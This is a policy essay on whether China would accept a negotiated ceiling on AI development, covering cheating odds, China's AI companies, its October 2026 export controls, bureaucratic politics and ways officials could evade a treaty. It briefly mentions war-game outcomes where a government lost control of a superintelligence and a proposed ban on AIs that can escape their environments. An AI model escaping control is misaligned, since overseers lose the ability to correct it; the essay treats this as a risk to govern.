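The same reader objects that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would gain from signing even if its secret project failed. The reader therefore considers this outcome much more likely than 10 percent. But the reader confuses two probabilities, since 10 percent is the chance that cheating succeeds, not the chance that Beijing tries it. China would also get the American slowdown by keeping its word, so the slowdown is a good reason to sign, but it is a reason to cheat only if China is unlikely to be caught or would lose little if it were.

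The objection does expose a gap in the original argument, because a small chance of success doesn't by itself make a gamble foolish. Suppose a secret project had an 8 percent chance of winning and a 50 percent chance of being discovered, which would end the deal. Cheating would be worth the risk if Beijing valued victory at more than about six times what it would lose with the deal (0.50 ÷ 0.08 = 6.25). Kokotajlo believes that sole control of superintelligence could bring control of the world, and a leader who agreed with him might well value it that highly.

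Players in the war games seem to have reasoned this way. Three or four of the games ended with an agreement that shut down most of the world's data centres, while the United States, China or both ran a small secret project on smuggled chips.

The threat of punishment might not deter a country from cheating either. The researcher Tom Davidson has pointed out that a country which destroys its rival's data centres must expect to lose its own, and a growing part of its economy with them. Beijing could bet that an American president would not attack. Kokotajlo replies that an attack should hurt the attacker this much, so that governments destroy data centres only to prevent something worse. He concedes that if the danger looked moderate, other countries might let the cheating continue and hope for the best.

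### The authors' own odds

80,000 Hours reports the authors' odds for the plan as 5 to 20 percent, while Friedman reports 3 to 15 percent. The higher range covers Plan A "or something like it", which explains at least some of the difference. In its introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Lawfare says he has already changed his view of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

These figures give a rough minimum for the probability that China wants a deal. The plan can happen only if both governments want it, and Kokotajlo thinks China is at least as likely to want it as the United States. If the two decisions were independent, China's probability would have to be at least the square root of the plan's. That is about 22 percent if the plan has a 5 percent chance and 45 percent if it has a 20 percent chance. The estimate would be less reliable if an accident frightened both governments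 at once, because their decisions would then not be independent. Still, the authors could give the plan low odds and think China fairly willing to accept a deal.

Friedman's other figure, the 48 percent risk of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, leaves a 52 percent chance that the deal survives in good order. If the risk were the same every year, the yearly chance of survival, multiplied by itself ten times, would have to give 0.52:

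1 − 0.52^(1/10) ≈ 0.063

The risk is therefore roughly 6 percent a year. The scenario requires the deal to last from 2029 to 2040, and the chance of it surviving all eleven years is slightly below one half.

The real risk of a breakdown would probably change over time. Kokotajlo expects each year of cooperation to give both countries more to lose if the deal collapsed, which should make it more stable. American elections work against this. In about two of the Plan A war games, a new administration removed the restrictions, raced to superintelligence and lost control of it.

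Beijing would also have to consider its position if the deal failed. If both sides destroyed the data centres they had built since signing, they would return to something like the balance of 2029, when the United States had more chips. But China would keep the research that American companies had published in the meantime. So a failed deal might leave China somewhat better off than no deal, provided the Americans actually lost their new data centres.

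### Who decides what is allowed?

Plan A says much more about how the two governments would watch each other than about how they would settle a disagreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* therefore calls it half a deal, and uses an episode set in 2031 as its example.

A Chinese company finds a promising way to make AIs that learn on the job. Because all research is public, the rest of the world notices at once. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators think it is dangerous because a model that keeps learning could pick up abilities that nobody has tested. The American president calls Xi, and after bargaining and threats, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too.

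The critique argues that countries sign agreements partly to avoid this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure so that the stronger party doesn't simply get its way. Plan A sets out no steps between arguing and destroying data centres. According to the critique, this gap would probably be hard to fill, because a procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. If only the two of them vote, they can deadlock, and if other countries vote too, either could be outvoted.

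Kokotajlo answers that his team debated how much structure to add and that he would welcome a better design. He also thinks openness plus case-by-case bargaining is a large improvement on the present. In the interview, he compares this arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose staffs talked constantly while their spies worked against each other.

The critic's follow-up is harder to answer. Radar can show that nuclear missiles are in the air, but no comparable signal shows that an AI project has become dangerous, and experts would disagree about whether one had. Beijing might fear that an unstable American president would destroy its data centres for reasons unrelated to AI. If it agreed, it would be accepting a definite danger from its main rival to reduce a vague one from AI.

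The 2031 episode also matters for judging whether China behaves believably. In the deal's first serious test, a Chinese company makes the discovery, Chinese regulators approve of it, and Beijing gives it up because Americans are afraid. Xi gets a matching American ban, but the Chinese company was ahead in the banned work. A Chinese leader might accept that once, but he would surely ask beforehand how often he would have to make such concessions.

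### Is there a price both capitals could accept?

Friedman argues that Washington is most likely to reject the terms that most attract Beijing. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to American methods and time to catch up. Without those terms, he writes, the deal would look to Beijing "less like arms control than technologically enforced containment".

Kokotajlo replies that the terms are negotiable. In the version his team wrote, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but locks in some of its lead in compute. If Americans find that too generous, they can ask for something else in return. He has no strong opinion about what the final terms should be.

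But this flexibility weakens the argument for Chinese consent. Beijing is supposed to agree because a tie is better than losing, yet the United States would keep more compute throughout. In the mid-2030s, when the two governments hold AI at about the level of the best human experts, every country would have AIs of similar ability, and its compute would determine how many it could run. A lasting American lead in compute would mean a larger American workforce of AI scientists, engineers and weapons designers, so the two countries would have equally good models but unequal power from using them.

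Zvi reports a similar objection from a critic named Yishan, who believes that China might accept equality in AI but never a treaty that enshrines American superiority. If so, Zvi thinks, there is probably no deal both sides would sign, since even a very wise American government couldn't grant equality without getting a lot in exchange. He isn't ready to conclude that Yishan is right, because many agreements looked impossible until events made the alternative worse, and with AI this powerful both countries would have a great deal to gain from an agreement.

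His reply is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't identify the terms. Plan A shows that a deal could contain something for each side, but not that Washington would offer enough for Beijing to accept. Any estimate of that has to start from what Beijing has asked for.

Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to do the same. Chinese leaders would have more reason to take the proposal seriously from a government that had already made a sacrifice. He expects China to catch up only slightly in the meantime, because so much of its progress comes from copying American work.

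### A complete halt, and a slowdown for one side

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offers Beijing a different bargain in the halt it drafted in November 2025. It would limit how much computation anyone could use to train an AI and restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using today's AI. MIRI argues for the halt by pointing to extinction, war and misuse, which threaten every country.

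Like Plan A, the draft would protect China from an American superintelligence, but it would not help Chinese companies catch up, because it restricts the research that Plan A would publish. If the halt came while the United States was ahead, American companies would keep the better models. Beijing would therefore have to fear superintelligence, or an American victory, more to find the draft attractive than to find Plan A attractive.

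A halt also makes cheating more tempting, because governments can no longer let the open projects advance fast enough to stay ahead of a hidden one. Kokotajlo says he might still switch to supporting a shutdown if he became convinced such agreements could last for decades.

MIRI's Nate Soares, whom Zvi quotes, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop altogether. If so, China could accept a ceiling first, and a halt only after its own scientists had seen what AIs near the ceiling could do.

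*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a short story in which China gets the US to slow AI development by threatening war. Fear of AI plays little part in the story, and the difficulty is getting Washington to believe the threat rather than getting Beijing to agree. Plan A contains a milder version of this pressure, with Kokotajlo telling Americans who don't fear AI that they should at least fear what frightened rivals might do to stop them.

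Most of the monitoring in this story falls on the United States. There is a technical reason for this, though it may also look like a concession that China forces. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of each country's chips. The United States owns 80 percent of the world's chips in the story, so it could hide 1.2 percent of the world total. China, with at most 20 percent, could hide no more than 0.3 percent. A secret American project could therefore be at least four times the size of any that China could build. Plan A's analysis concentrates on Chinese cheating, but a Chinese leader would have more reason to worry about American cheating.

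## Is China running a single national AI project?

*AI 2027* depicts China's leading AI companies working as a single project by the end of 2026, with more than 80 percent of new AI chips going to one guarded site. As of December 2026, the real companies are still separate and compete hard for users, customers and investors. If a national project exists, it is not publicly visible.

Beijing's intentions are harder to establish than the state of the industry. A government would build data centres and support its chipmakers whether it wanted to spread AI through its economy or was preparing to race for superintelligence.

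### Who builds China's models

In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) considers models from at least seven Chinese developers a serious threat to American security: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Remler works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His list leaves out ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, although he also describes its new models.

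Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent are large internet companies that can fund AI from their other businesses. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, and MiniMax are younger companies that went public around the start of 2026. Moonshot was expected to follow, according to the analyst Paul Triolo in DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that used AI to build financial models. By May 2026 it was preparing to take outside investment, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution in a New York Times interview, *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026). Chan valued the more successful start-ups at $40 billion to $50 billion each, when OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion.

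Their rivalry was easy to see around the Lunar New Year of 2026. Zhipu released its GLM-5 model on 11 February, and Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba released upgrades over the following weeks. Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu also competed for ordinary users by building their chatbots into holiday cash giveaways and online shopping. Tencent's chatbot passed 50 million daily users during the holiday, Remler reports. In March, OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, became a craze in China, and every major technology company launched its own version within days. If the state had pooled these companies to catch up with America, it would have had little reason to let them each build the same product.

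Most of these companies give away their models' weights, partly because they are short of chips. Charles Sun of Yale, writing for DigiChina, calls this a rational commercial bet. A company without enough computing power to compete on model size can give its model away and compete on efficiency. Free models also attract foreign developers, who can adapt them with their own data, and Chan thinks this has won Chinese companies many users abroad. Baidu, however, keeps its ERNIE 5.0 model closed.

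Open release also lets Chinese companies use each other's trained models, which is one benefit of a national project, without a merger. In *AI 2027*, the companies begin to share trained models only after the General Secretary brings the companies together. In reality, Moonshot's engineers can download DeepSeek's latest model the day it comes out. Engineers in California can download it too, which is one reason a government trying to overtake the United States in secret would want open release to stop.

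### Where the chips are

China's AI chips are scattered among many owners. Local governments built data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. State-owned companies and government agencies have long preferred to keep their own machines. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, cites a state-backed estimate that China's cloud utilisation is about 28 percent, against roughly 60 percent in the United States. Many small data centres therefore compete for the same limited supply of chips and use them less efficiently than a big cloud company would.

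The companies don't all use the same kind of chip either. Alibaba designs its own and has shipped hundreds of thousands of these chips, some in clusters that serve more than 400 clients. Zhipu has adapted its models to chips from Huawei and from Cambricon, another Chinese designer. If the Politburo ordered the companies to pool this equipment, engineers would still have to make the different chips and software work together or give each type a separate job.

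China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy from 2026 to 2030, aims to pool computing power through a national network that sends work to data centres with spare capacity. This helps a hospital or a small company that needs to run a model. It is much less useful for training a frontier model, which usually requires a great many chips with very fast connections between them. But the plan also raises the possibility of "ultra-large" computing clusters, which would suit a national project well.

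### What the state can make companies do

AI appears 52 times in the new plan, up from six in the previous one, according to the economist Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina. Most of the attention goes to "AI Plus", a policy of spreading AI through industry, science, public services and government. The plan contains one modest reference to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. It encourages exploring paths towards "general-purpose AI". AGI doesn't appear in the government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year.

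The state pays for much of this indirectly. Some large banks aim to increase their lending to innovative companies by around 30 percent, and loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. Public agencies are to buy more computing services, and the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when agencies compare bids. Energy subsidies have reportedly halved the electricity bills of some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. A company that wants government contracts therefore has good reason to make its models run on Huawei's chips, even if nobody orders it to.

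Sun concludes that the state shapes the conditions in which companies make choices but does not tell them which models to build. The plan promises "greater autonomy" to leading companies working on state-funded projects, including more freedom to choose their technical approach and partners. In August 2026 the internet regulator published a separate programme to help digital companies of all sizes grow and compete abroad, as Trivium China discussed on its podcast. Neither policy fits well with a plan to merge the industry.

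Sun's description is too mild for some cases. According to Chan, Chinese AI companies badly wanted Nvidia's H200 chip when Washington allowed its sale to China, but Beijing largely turned the offer down to protect its own chip industry, and the companies had to accept the decision. They must also register their models, follow censorship rules and pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public.

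The Chinese state can even block the sale of a company that has left the country. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. By August, Manus had declared itself independent again. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, describes the affair as an important push towards the export controls that followed.

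### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, including 23 in AI that cover models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Officials had been discussing controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu since June. At that stage the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

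The draft rules are closer to the lighter end. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners can go on using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, even if the models contain restricted technology. The controls apply when a company transfers the technology itself, for example by licensing it to a foreign firm or installing an unpublished model on a customer's servers abroad. Exports that would be illegal altogether include models trained on the most sensitive national data, and agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

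A model's core technology falls under the restrictions if it meets any one of three tests: at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Several well-known Chinese models already qualify, but publishing the weights removes most of the practical effect:

| Model | Developer | Test it meets | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
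| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | More than 2 trillion parameters | Published version exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | More than 2 trillion parameters | Published version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | World's top ten, with 1.6 trillion parameters | Exempt, as its weights are public |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | More than 2 trillion parameters | No exemption, as the model is closed |

Companies would still need a licence to publish a new restricted model, but approval would come almost automatically with the application, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), the state news agency Xinhua's account of the draft. A company could therefore face closer scrutiny for licensing its model to one firm in Singapore than for releasing it to everyone in the world.

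Exporters had to start registering immediately, while the ministries collected comments until 15 November. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

The draft suggests that in October 2026 Beijing expected its companies to keep selling and publishing advanced models separately. Officials had considered keeping the best models in China but proposed something much weaker. In July, Trivium's analysts had described officials as weighing the competitiveness of Chinese models against security risks, and competitiveness seems to have mattered a lot. But the ministries can revise the list at any time. They now have a working definition of a frontier model and a growing register of companies that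 want to export one. Both would help a government that later decided to take control.

### The case that Beijing wants adoption more than superintelligence

Chan argues that China's leaders see AI differently from Silicon Valley. They treated the internet as something to build into schools, hospitals and government offices, and he thinks they see AI in much the same way. They also have a practical use for it. China's workforce has been shrinking for about a decade, many young people don't want factory jobs, and the leadership doesn't want to lose manufacturing. Robots could fill the gap without superintelligence. Some company founders are more ambitious. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI, but Chan doubts that Beijing shares that goal.

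His best evidence is that China turned down the H200s, even though this hurt its best AI companies. A government racing to build AGI would have bought as many as it could before Washington changed its mind. Published plans are weaker evidence, because a government with a secret project would probably publish the same ones.

Even so, the decision is compatible with a slower race. Beijing might want superintelligence but expect it to take ten or fifteen years, in which case an independent chip industry would be worth more than a few hundred thousand American chips today. Chan calls China's approach a medium- to long-term bet. Beijing may also prefer adoption and still worry about falling behind. Chan says that Chinese companies are still trying to keep pace with the best American models, and Chorzempa notes that the Five-Year Plan mentions "fierce international competition", much like the language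 of the Trump administration's AI plan.

### The case that a national project could appear quickly

Remler begins with the Party's power over companies. A 2017 law obliges every organisation and citizen to assist Chinese intelligence work. Military-civil fusion, a policy that became a national priority the same year, is meant to make commercial breakthroughs available to the army. Remler admits that practical friction slows this, but he argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse a Party request. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies it believes support the Chinese military, and Beijing called the list discriminatory, according to CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese trade-security centre.

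This is good evidence, supported by the Manus affair, that Beijing could take over the industry, but not that it has done so or plans to. The Party has had the same power over property developers and carmakers for decades and has usually let them compete. Chan adds that China tried to run technology from the top under Mao and "failed miserably". Officials who remember this may hesitate to put their best AI companies under one director, though fear of an American breakthrough could overcome their doubts.

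A takeover would also take time to produce results. Beijing could appoint a director and seize data centres in a week, but researchers from rival companies would still need to agree on a design, and the companies would still have different types of chips. *AI 2027* allows about half a year for this.

A hidden project is harder to dismiss, because companies' public behaviour can't rule it out. Chan thinks the United States would notice one large enough to matter, since it would need huge amounts of equipment, construction and electricity, and American intelligence already watches China's nuclear build-up. The secret centre in *AI 2040* has the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the centre would draw about 700 megawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. A hydroelectric station might supply that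 discreetly, but *AI 2040* treats a project of this size as too small to be worth the risk. A bigger one would take so many chips out of China's supply that Alibaba and its competitors would run short.

### Signs that would tell them apart

Chip purchases are the most useful thing to watch. Chan's argument would be much weaker if Beijing let its companies buy every American chip on offer, or told Huawei to fill one customer's orders before anyone else's. It would be stronger if Beijing kept refusing to allow those purchases.

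New data centres are harder to interpret. A giant cluster that rents computing power to hundreds of businesses fits AI Plus, whereas one with its own power supply and no outside customers would look like a national project. Satellite pictures can show buildings and power lines, but analysts would need sales records or informants to learn who was using the machines.

A halt in open-weight releases could also be an early warning of a single national project. One company might stop publishing for commercial reasons, as Alibaba could if it thought a closed model would earn more. But if Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all stopped within a few months, and the final export rules no longer offered automatic licences, a state decision would be the more likely explanation. The same would be true if well-known researchers suddenly disappeared from several companies' papers.

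Changes in official language alone would mean less. But a funded target for AGI in the annual work report would clearly depart from current policy.

### What this means for a ceiling on AI

If China had one state laboratory, its leaders could accept a capability ceiling with a single order. The state would bear the losses, and any opposition would come from officials and soldiers who argued in private. Inspectors would have one main site to visit, although it would probably be among the most secret places in the country.

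As the industry stands, a ceiling would constrain companies with shareholders, lenders and customers, and it would hurt some more than others. Tencent can go on adding today's models to its messaging app, but Moonshot and Zhipu depend much more on having a better model next year. Local governments that had paid for data centres might also object. Companies already have some access to the officials who write the rules. The commerce ministry consulted major firms before it published the October draft, according to *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's answers to reporters as published by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻. The firms' advice may partly explain why the ministry chose such a mild version.

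Enforcement would also take more work. China's current rules mostly apply when a company offers a model to the public or sends technology abroad, while a ceiling would have to apply during training. Regulators would need to know what was running in the data centres of a dozen companies and in the scattered machine rooms of state firms and agencies. They would also have to decide how to handle open-weight models just below the ceiling, since anyone could download one and try to train it further. The safest answer might be to stop publishing such models, but Chinese companies would then lose one of their best ways of winning users abroad.

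Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing for DigiChina, describes Beijing's habit of letting a new industry grow with few restrictions, then intervening quickly once the dangers become obvious, as it did with internet companies. A serious AI accident could therefore bring strict domestic limits faster than the present rules suggest. American testers would also have an easier time, because they can already download most of the leading Chinese models and measure what they can do, which would be impossible with a secret laboratory's models.

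If Chan is right about Beijing's priorities, China's leaders would give up little they want by accepting a cap on AI capabilities somewhat above today's models, since robots, factory software and public services don't require superintelligence. But leaders who don't expect superintelligence soon also have less reason to fear the US building it, and so less reason to let American auditors into Alibaba's data centres to prevent it.

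## Does one leader decide, or a bureaucracy?

To limit AI, Chinese officials would have to choose a limit, turn it into rules and make a dozen companies obey them. Most scenarios describe only the choice, which they attribute to "the General Secretary" or "the CCP". This keeps the story simple, but it assumes that the government acts as a single decision-maker. Treating it as a bureaucracy leads to different conclusions about how fast China could agree to limits and how well it would keep them.

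### One mind or many offices

The political scientist Graham Allison compared the two theories in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis. In the unitary model, a government behaves like a single person who weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each option and picks the best. The leaders in *AI 2027* reason this way when they compare stealing an American model now with waiting for a better one. Allison thought the unitary model left out a great deal. In the bureaucratic model, large organisations mostly do what their routines have prepared them to do, and senior officials bargain with one another, each seeing the problem from the perspective of the office they run.

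The Soviet missile operation in Cuba depended on secrecy, yet soldiers built the sites without camouflage and American spy planes photographed them. An analyst who treats the Soviet government as a single decision-maker has to suppose that it wanted the Americans to see the missiles. Allison argued instead that the crews built the sites as they always had inside the Soviet Union, where nobody needed to hide them.

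Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found something similar in China. Their *Policy Making in China* (1988) followed decisions about offshore oil, coal and the Three Gorges dam. A Chinese ministry and a Chinese province hold the same rank, so neither can give the other orders. Disputes rise until they reach someone who outranks both sides. The few people who do are short of time and tend to wait for a consensus, so policy comes out slowly and in pieces. Scholars call this fragmented authority. The evidence came mostly from energy investment, where ministries and provinces had money and land to bargain with, so the finding may not apply to security policy.

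Xi Jinping has since centralized a lot of power. In 2018 he removed the presidential term limit and turned several of the Party's informal coordinating groups into permanent commissions that stand above the ministries. Wen-Hsuan Tsai and Wang Zhou, writing in 2019, called the result "integrated fragmentation" because the groups make agencies work together but leave their separate interests in place. Susan Shirk writes in *Overreach* (2022) that this centralization also leads officials who want to prove their loyalty to carry out Xi's wishes to excess and keep bad news from him.

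Central leaders and ministries both shape China's AI policy, though accounts of it often cover only the central control. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, note that other writers describe the system as comprehensive and top-down, with little room for anyone below to act independently. Sheehan's 2026 guide, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, reports that ministries and agencies have written almost all of China's AI regulations, while the bodies above them set the direction and give approval. Xi used to chair the Party commission on cyberspace, but his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, chairs the commission on science and technology.

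### Who would have a say

A serious agreement on limits would affect at least ten kinds of organisation. The jobs below come mostly from Sheehan's guide. The last column is inferred from those jobs, not from declared positions.

| Body | Its part in AI policy | What it would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission, with the science ministry as its office | Long-term strategy and research funding | Freedom for basic research |
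| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; registers and tests models | Tests that it runs itself, and no foreign say over political content |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency | Coordinates AI policy; leads AI Plus | A ceiling high enough to leave AI Plus alone |
| Industry ministry | Industrial uses and technical standards | Chinese standards, and light rules for factory AI |
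| Foreign ministry | International talks on AI | Equal standing with Washington and a role for developing countries |
| Commerce ministry | Export controls and trade talks | Relief from American controls |
| People's Liberation Army | Military AI | An exemption for its data centres |
| State security and public security ministries | Intelligence, software vulnerabilities and policing | No foreign auditors near sensitive sites |
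| Local governments | Subsidies and data centres | Growth, and busy data centres |
| AI companies | Build the models | More chips, and equal limits on American rivals |

The companies' wish for chips is better documented than most of these. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes that participants at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai also said they wanted Washington to take Chinese firms off its trade blacklists.

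Several of these bodies would disagree about Plan A's ceiling. The commerce ministry might welcome a deal that brought in American chips, while the security ministries would see American auditors as spies. The NDRC could try to broker a compromise among the civilian ministries, but it can't give orders to the army, which Xi commands. Any ceiling that covered military data centres would therefore need his approval, even if the ministries agreed.

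The NDRC's authority is also somewhat unclear. Sheehan writes that the leadership apparently made it the coordinator of AI policy after ChatGPT appeared, but never announced this, and outsiders don't know how the coordination works or whether it works well. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that no Chinese agency has a clear mandate to judge how dangerous the most advanced models are, and that there is similar confusion in Washington.

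In 2024, Chinese agencies competed for control of a planned AI safety institute, which China hoped would qualify it for a new international network of such institutes. The debate ran through the summer and autumn. The government eventually chose an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in early 2025. Sheehan heard that it is under the NDRC, but he can't tell whether it has any power beyond that of its members.

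Sheehan observes that the Chinese officials with experience of dealing with Americans often lack power, and that the powerful ones often have little experience of foreigners or little wish to meet them. The ministry leading the talks can also change, which can change what China asks for even if Xi's own views stay the same. Diplomats led the Chinese side in Geneva in 2024, and the foreign ministry has a coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, whose public work includes promoting Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). But the two governments held their first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency within their trade talks in September 2026, and China's commerce ministry announced it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

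If China really made the treaty offers in *AI 2027*, Americans would first have to work out whether the army and the security services had agreed to them, or whether the foreign ministry was trying out an idea.

### Nine years of work on an AI law

China's attempt to write a national AI law is a useful test of the two models, because officials have announced many of the steps. In its 2017 AI development plan, the State Council aimed to have a first framework of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025). The science ministry led the work at the time, and the state regulated AI very little.

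The CAC took over as the main regulator between 2020 and 2022. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that many in the Party believed China had largely caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, and that the economy seemed strong enough to withstand strict rules. The CAC issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and officials and scholars began to discuss a comprehensive law. In an earlier article, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan thought these rules were laying the groundwork for such a law.

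ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Chinese companies had nothing as good. China's economic growth fell to about 3 percent that year. The CAC nevertheless published a very strict draft on generative AI in April 2023, which would have made developers guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. Scholars held roundtables and published amendments, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly.

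Under the final version in July, developers only had to take effective measures to improve their data. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* describes the same softening in a related technical standard, which lost a requirement to blacklist bad data sources. The NDRC signed the final regulation second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. The order of signatures is one measure of influence in Beijing, and the NDRC had previously played only a limited role in AI policy.

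The national AI law was supposed to follow, and the State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, among the bills it was preparing to send to the legislature. In July 2024 a meeting of the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. But the State Council dropped the draft law from its 2025 plan and promised only to advance legislation for AI's "sound development". Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) concluded that the law had not become a higher priority for the government.

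Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, denied that this was a demotion. She pointed out that bills often disappear from annual plans and still become law, and argued that the broader wording would let the government work on several related laws together. She may be right about the intention, but the bill was no longer mentioned by name and had lost its place in the queue, and neither had changed a year later.

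The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), the legislature's work plan for the year, lists 34 bills for review, none of them an AI law. AI is in a lower category, along with possible changes to the laws on tourism and blood donation. Officials are to research and draft legislation in this category, and the legislature will take up the results if circumstances allow. In its annual report in March, the legislature had promised only more research, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026).

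The government sounded keener than the legislature. Its plan, published on the same day in May as the legislature's, called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). The technology site IT Home reported that an NDRC spokesman promised on 31 July to speed up the AI law. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, repeated the promise on 3 November and described a basic, comprehensive law, separate legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The report in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, gave no dates for these measures and noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

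### Two explanations for the delay

In the unitary account, the leadership has delayed the law on purpose. The Carnegie Endowment finds a cycle in which Beijing tightens control over technology when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels behind, which fits the shift in 2023 well. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that China deals with urgent problems through narrow rules first. He said a general law should wait until the state understands the technology and its uses and has learned from its own experience of regulating. Angela Huyue Zhang points out in DigiChina that the Five-Year Plan endorses Beijing's habit of regulating late, under the name "trigger-based regulation". But a technology that changes every few months may never seem ready for a general law.

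The bureaucratic account starts from the fight over the 2023 rules. A law would settle who registers models, who tests them and who can punish a company, so every agency in the table has a reason to argue over the draft or prefer the present arrangement. Companies that had softened one regulation would try to soften the next. This account explains why officials keep promising to move quickly without naming a date. But there is little direct evidence that ministries are fighting over the bill, and the quarrel over the safety institute is only an analogy.

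The legislature's plan helps to reconcile the two. It allows legislators to take up, at a suitable time, any law needed to carry out the Party leadership's decisions, including those on national security and new productive forces, a phrase that covers AI. It also requires them to refer major questions to the leadership. So Xi could have prioritized an AI law in any of these years. He evidently didn't care enough to do so, and while he left it alone, the agencies had more room to shape its pace and content to suit their interests.

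The same could happen to an international agreement to limit AI. Xi could push one through if he wanted it, but if he merely didn't object, the ministries might discuss it for years.

### How officials and companies could defeat a signed treaty

The campaign group ControlAI proposes a strict agreement in *A Narrow Path*, the first phase of which would stop the development of the most powerful AI for 20 years. Governments would ban AIs that improve other AIs or can escape from their environments, and require licences for models above a certain size. National regulators independent of politicians would enforce these rules, and could halt training, revoke licences and dissolve companies.

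A red-teaming exercise, in which a critic deliberately looks for ways to make a plan fail, tested the proposal against Chinese politics. It assumed that China had signed and then looked for weak points:

- **Regulators.** Officials under pressure from ministries, localities and companies let small violations pass, such as one incomplete report about a training run, until a company is building something the treaty forbids.
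- **Local governments.** A province protects its most successful AI company by delaying inspections and filtering what Beijing hears.
- **Companies.** A developer keeps each training run below the licensing threshold, uses chips from the grey market, and combines the results into a stronger model after passing its audit.
- **The national leadership.** Once China can make enough good chips for itself, it has less to lose by leaving and may drop the treaty.

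The danger that local officials would evade limits has the best precedent. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories. They stopped only after Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. An AI data centre is easier to find than thousands of chimneys, but it is much harder to check what its chips are computing than to spot smoke.

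The case against regulators is weaker than it looks. One of its examples is Ant Group, the payments company whose share sale the authorities halted at the last minute in 2020. This does show that Chinese regulators lack independence from the leadership. But the leadership was demanding tougher treatment of a powerful company, so the same lack of independence could help a treaty that Xi supported. The companies' trick of combining several small models might also fail, because this doesn't usually produce a much more capable model. A company might do better to spread one large training run over several data centres and report each part separately.

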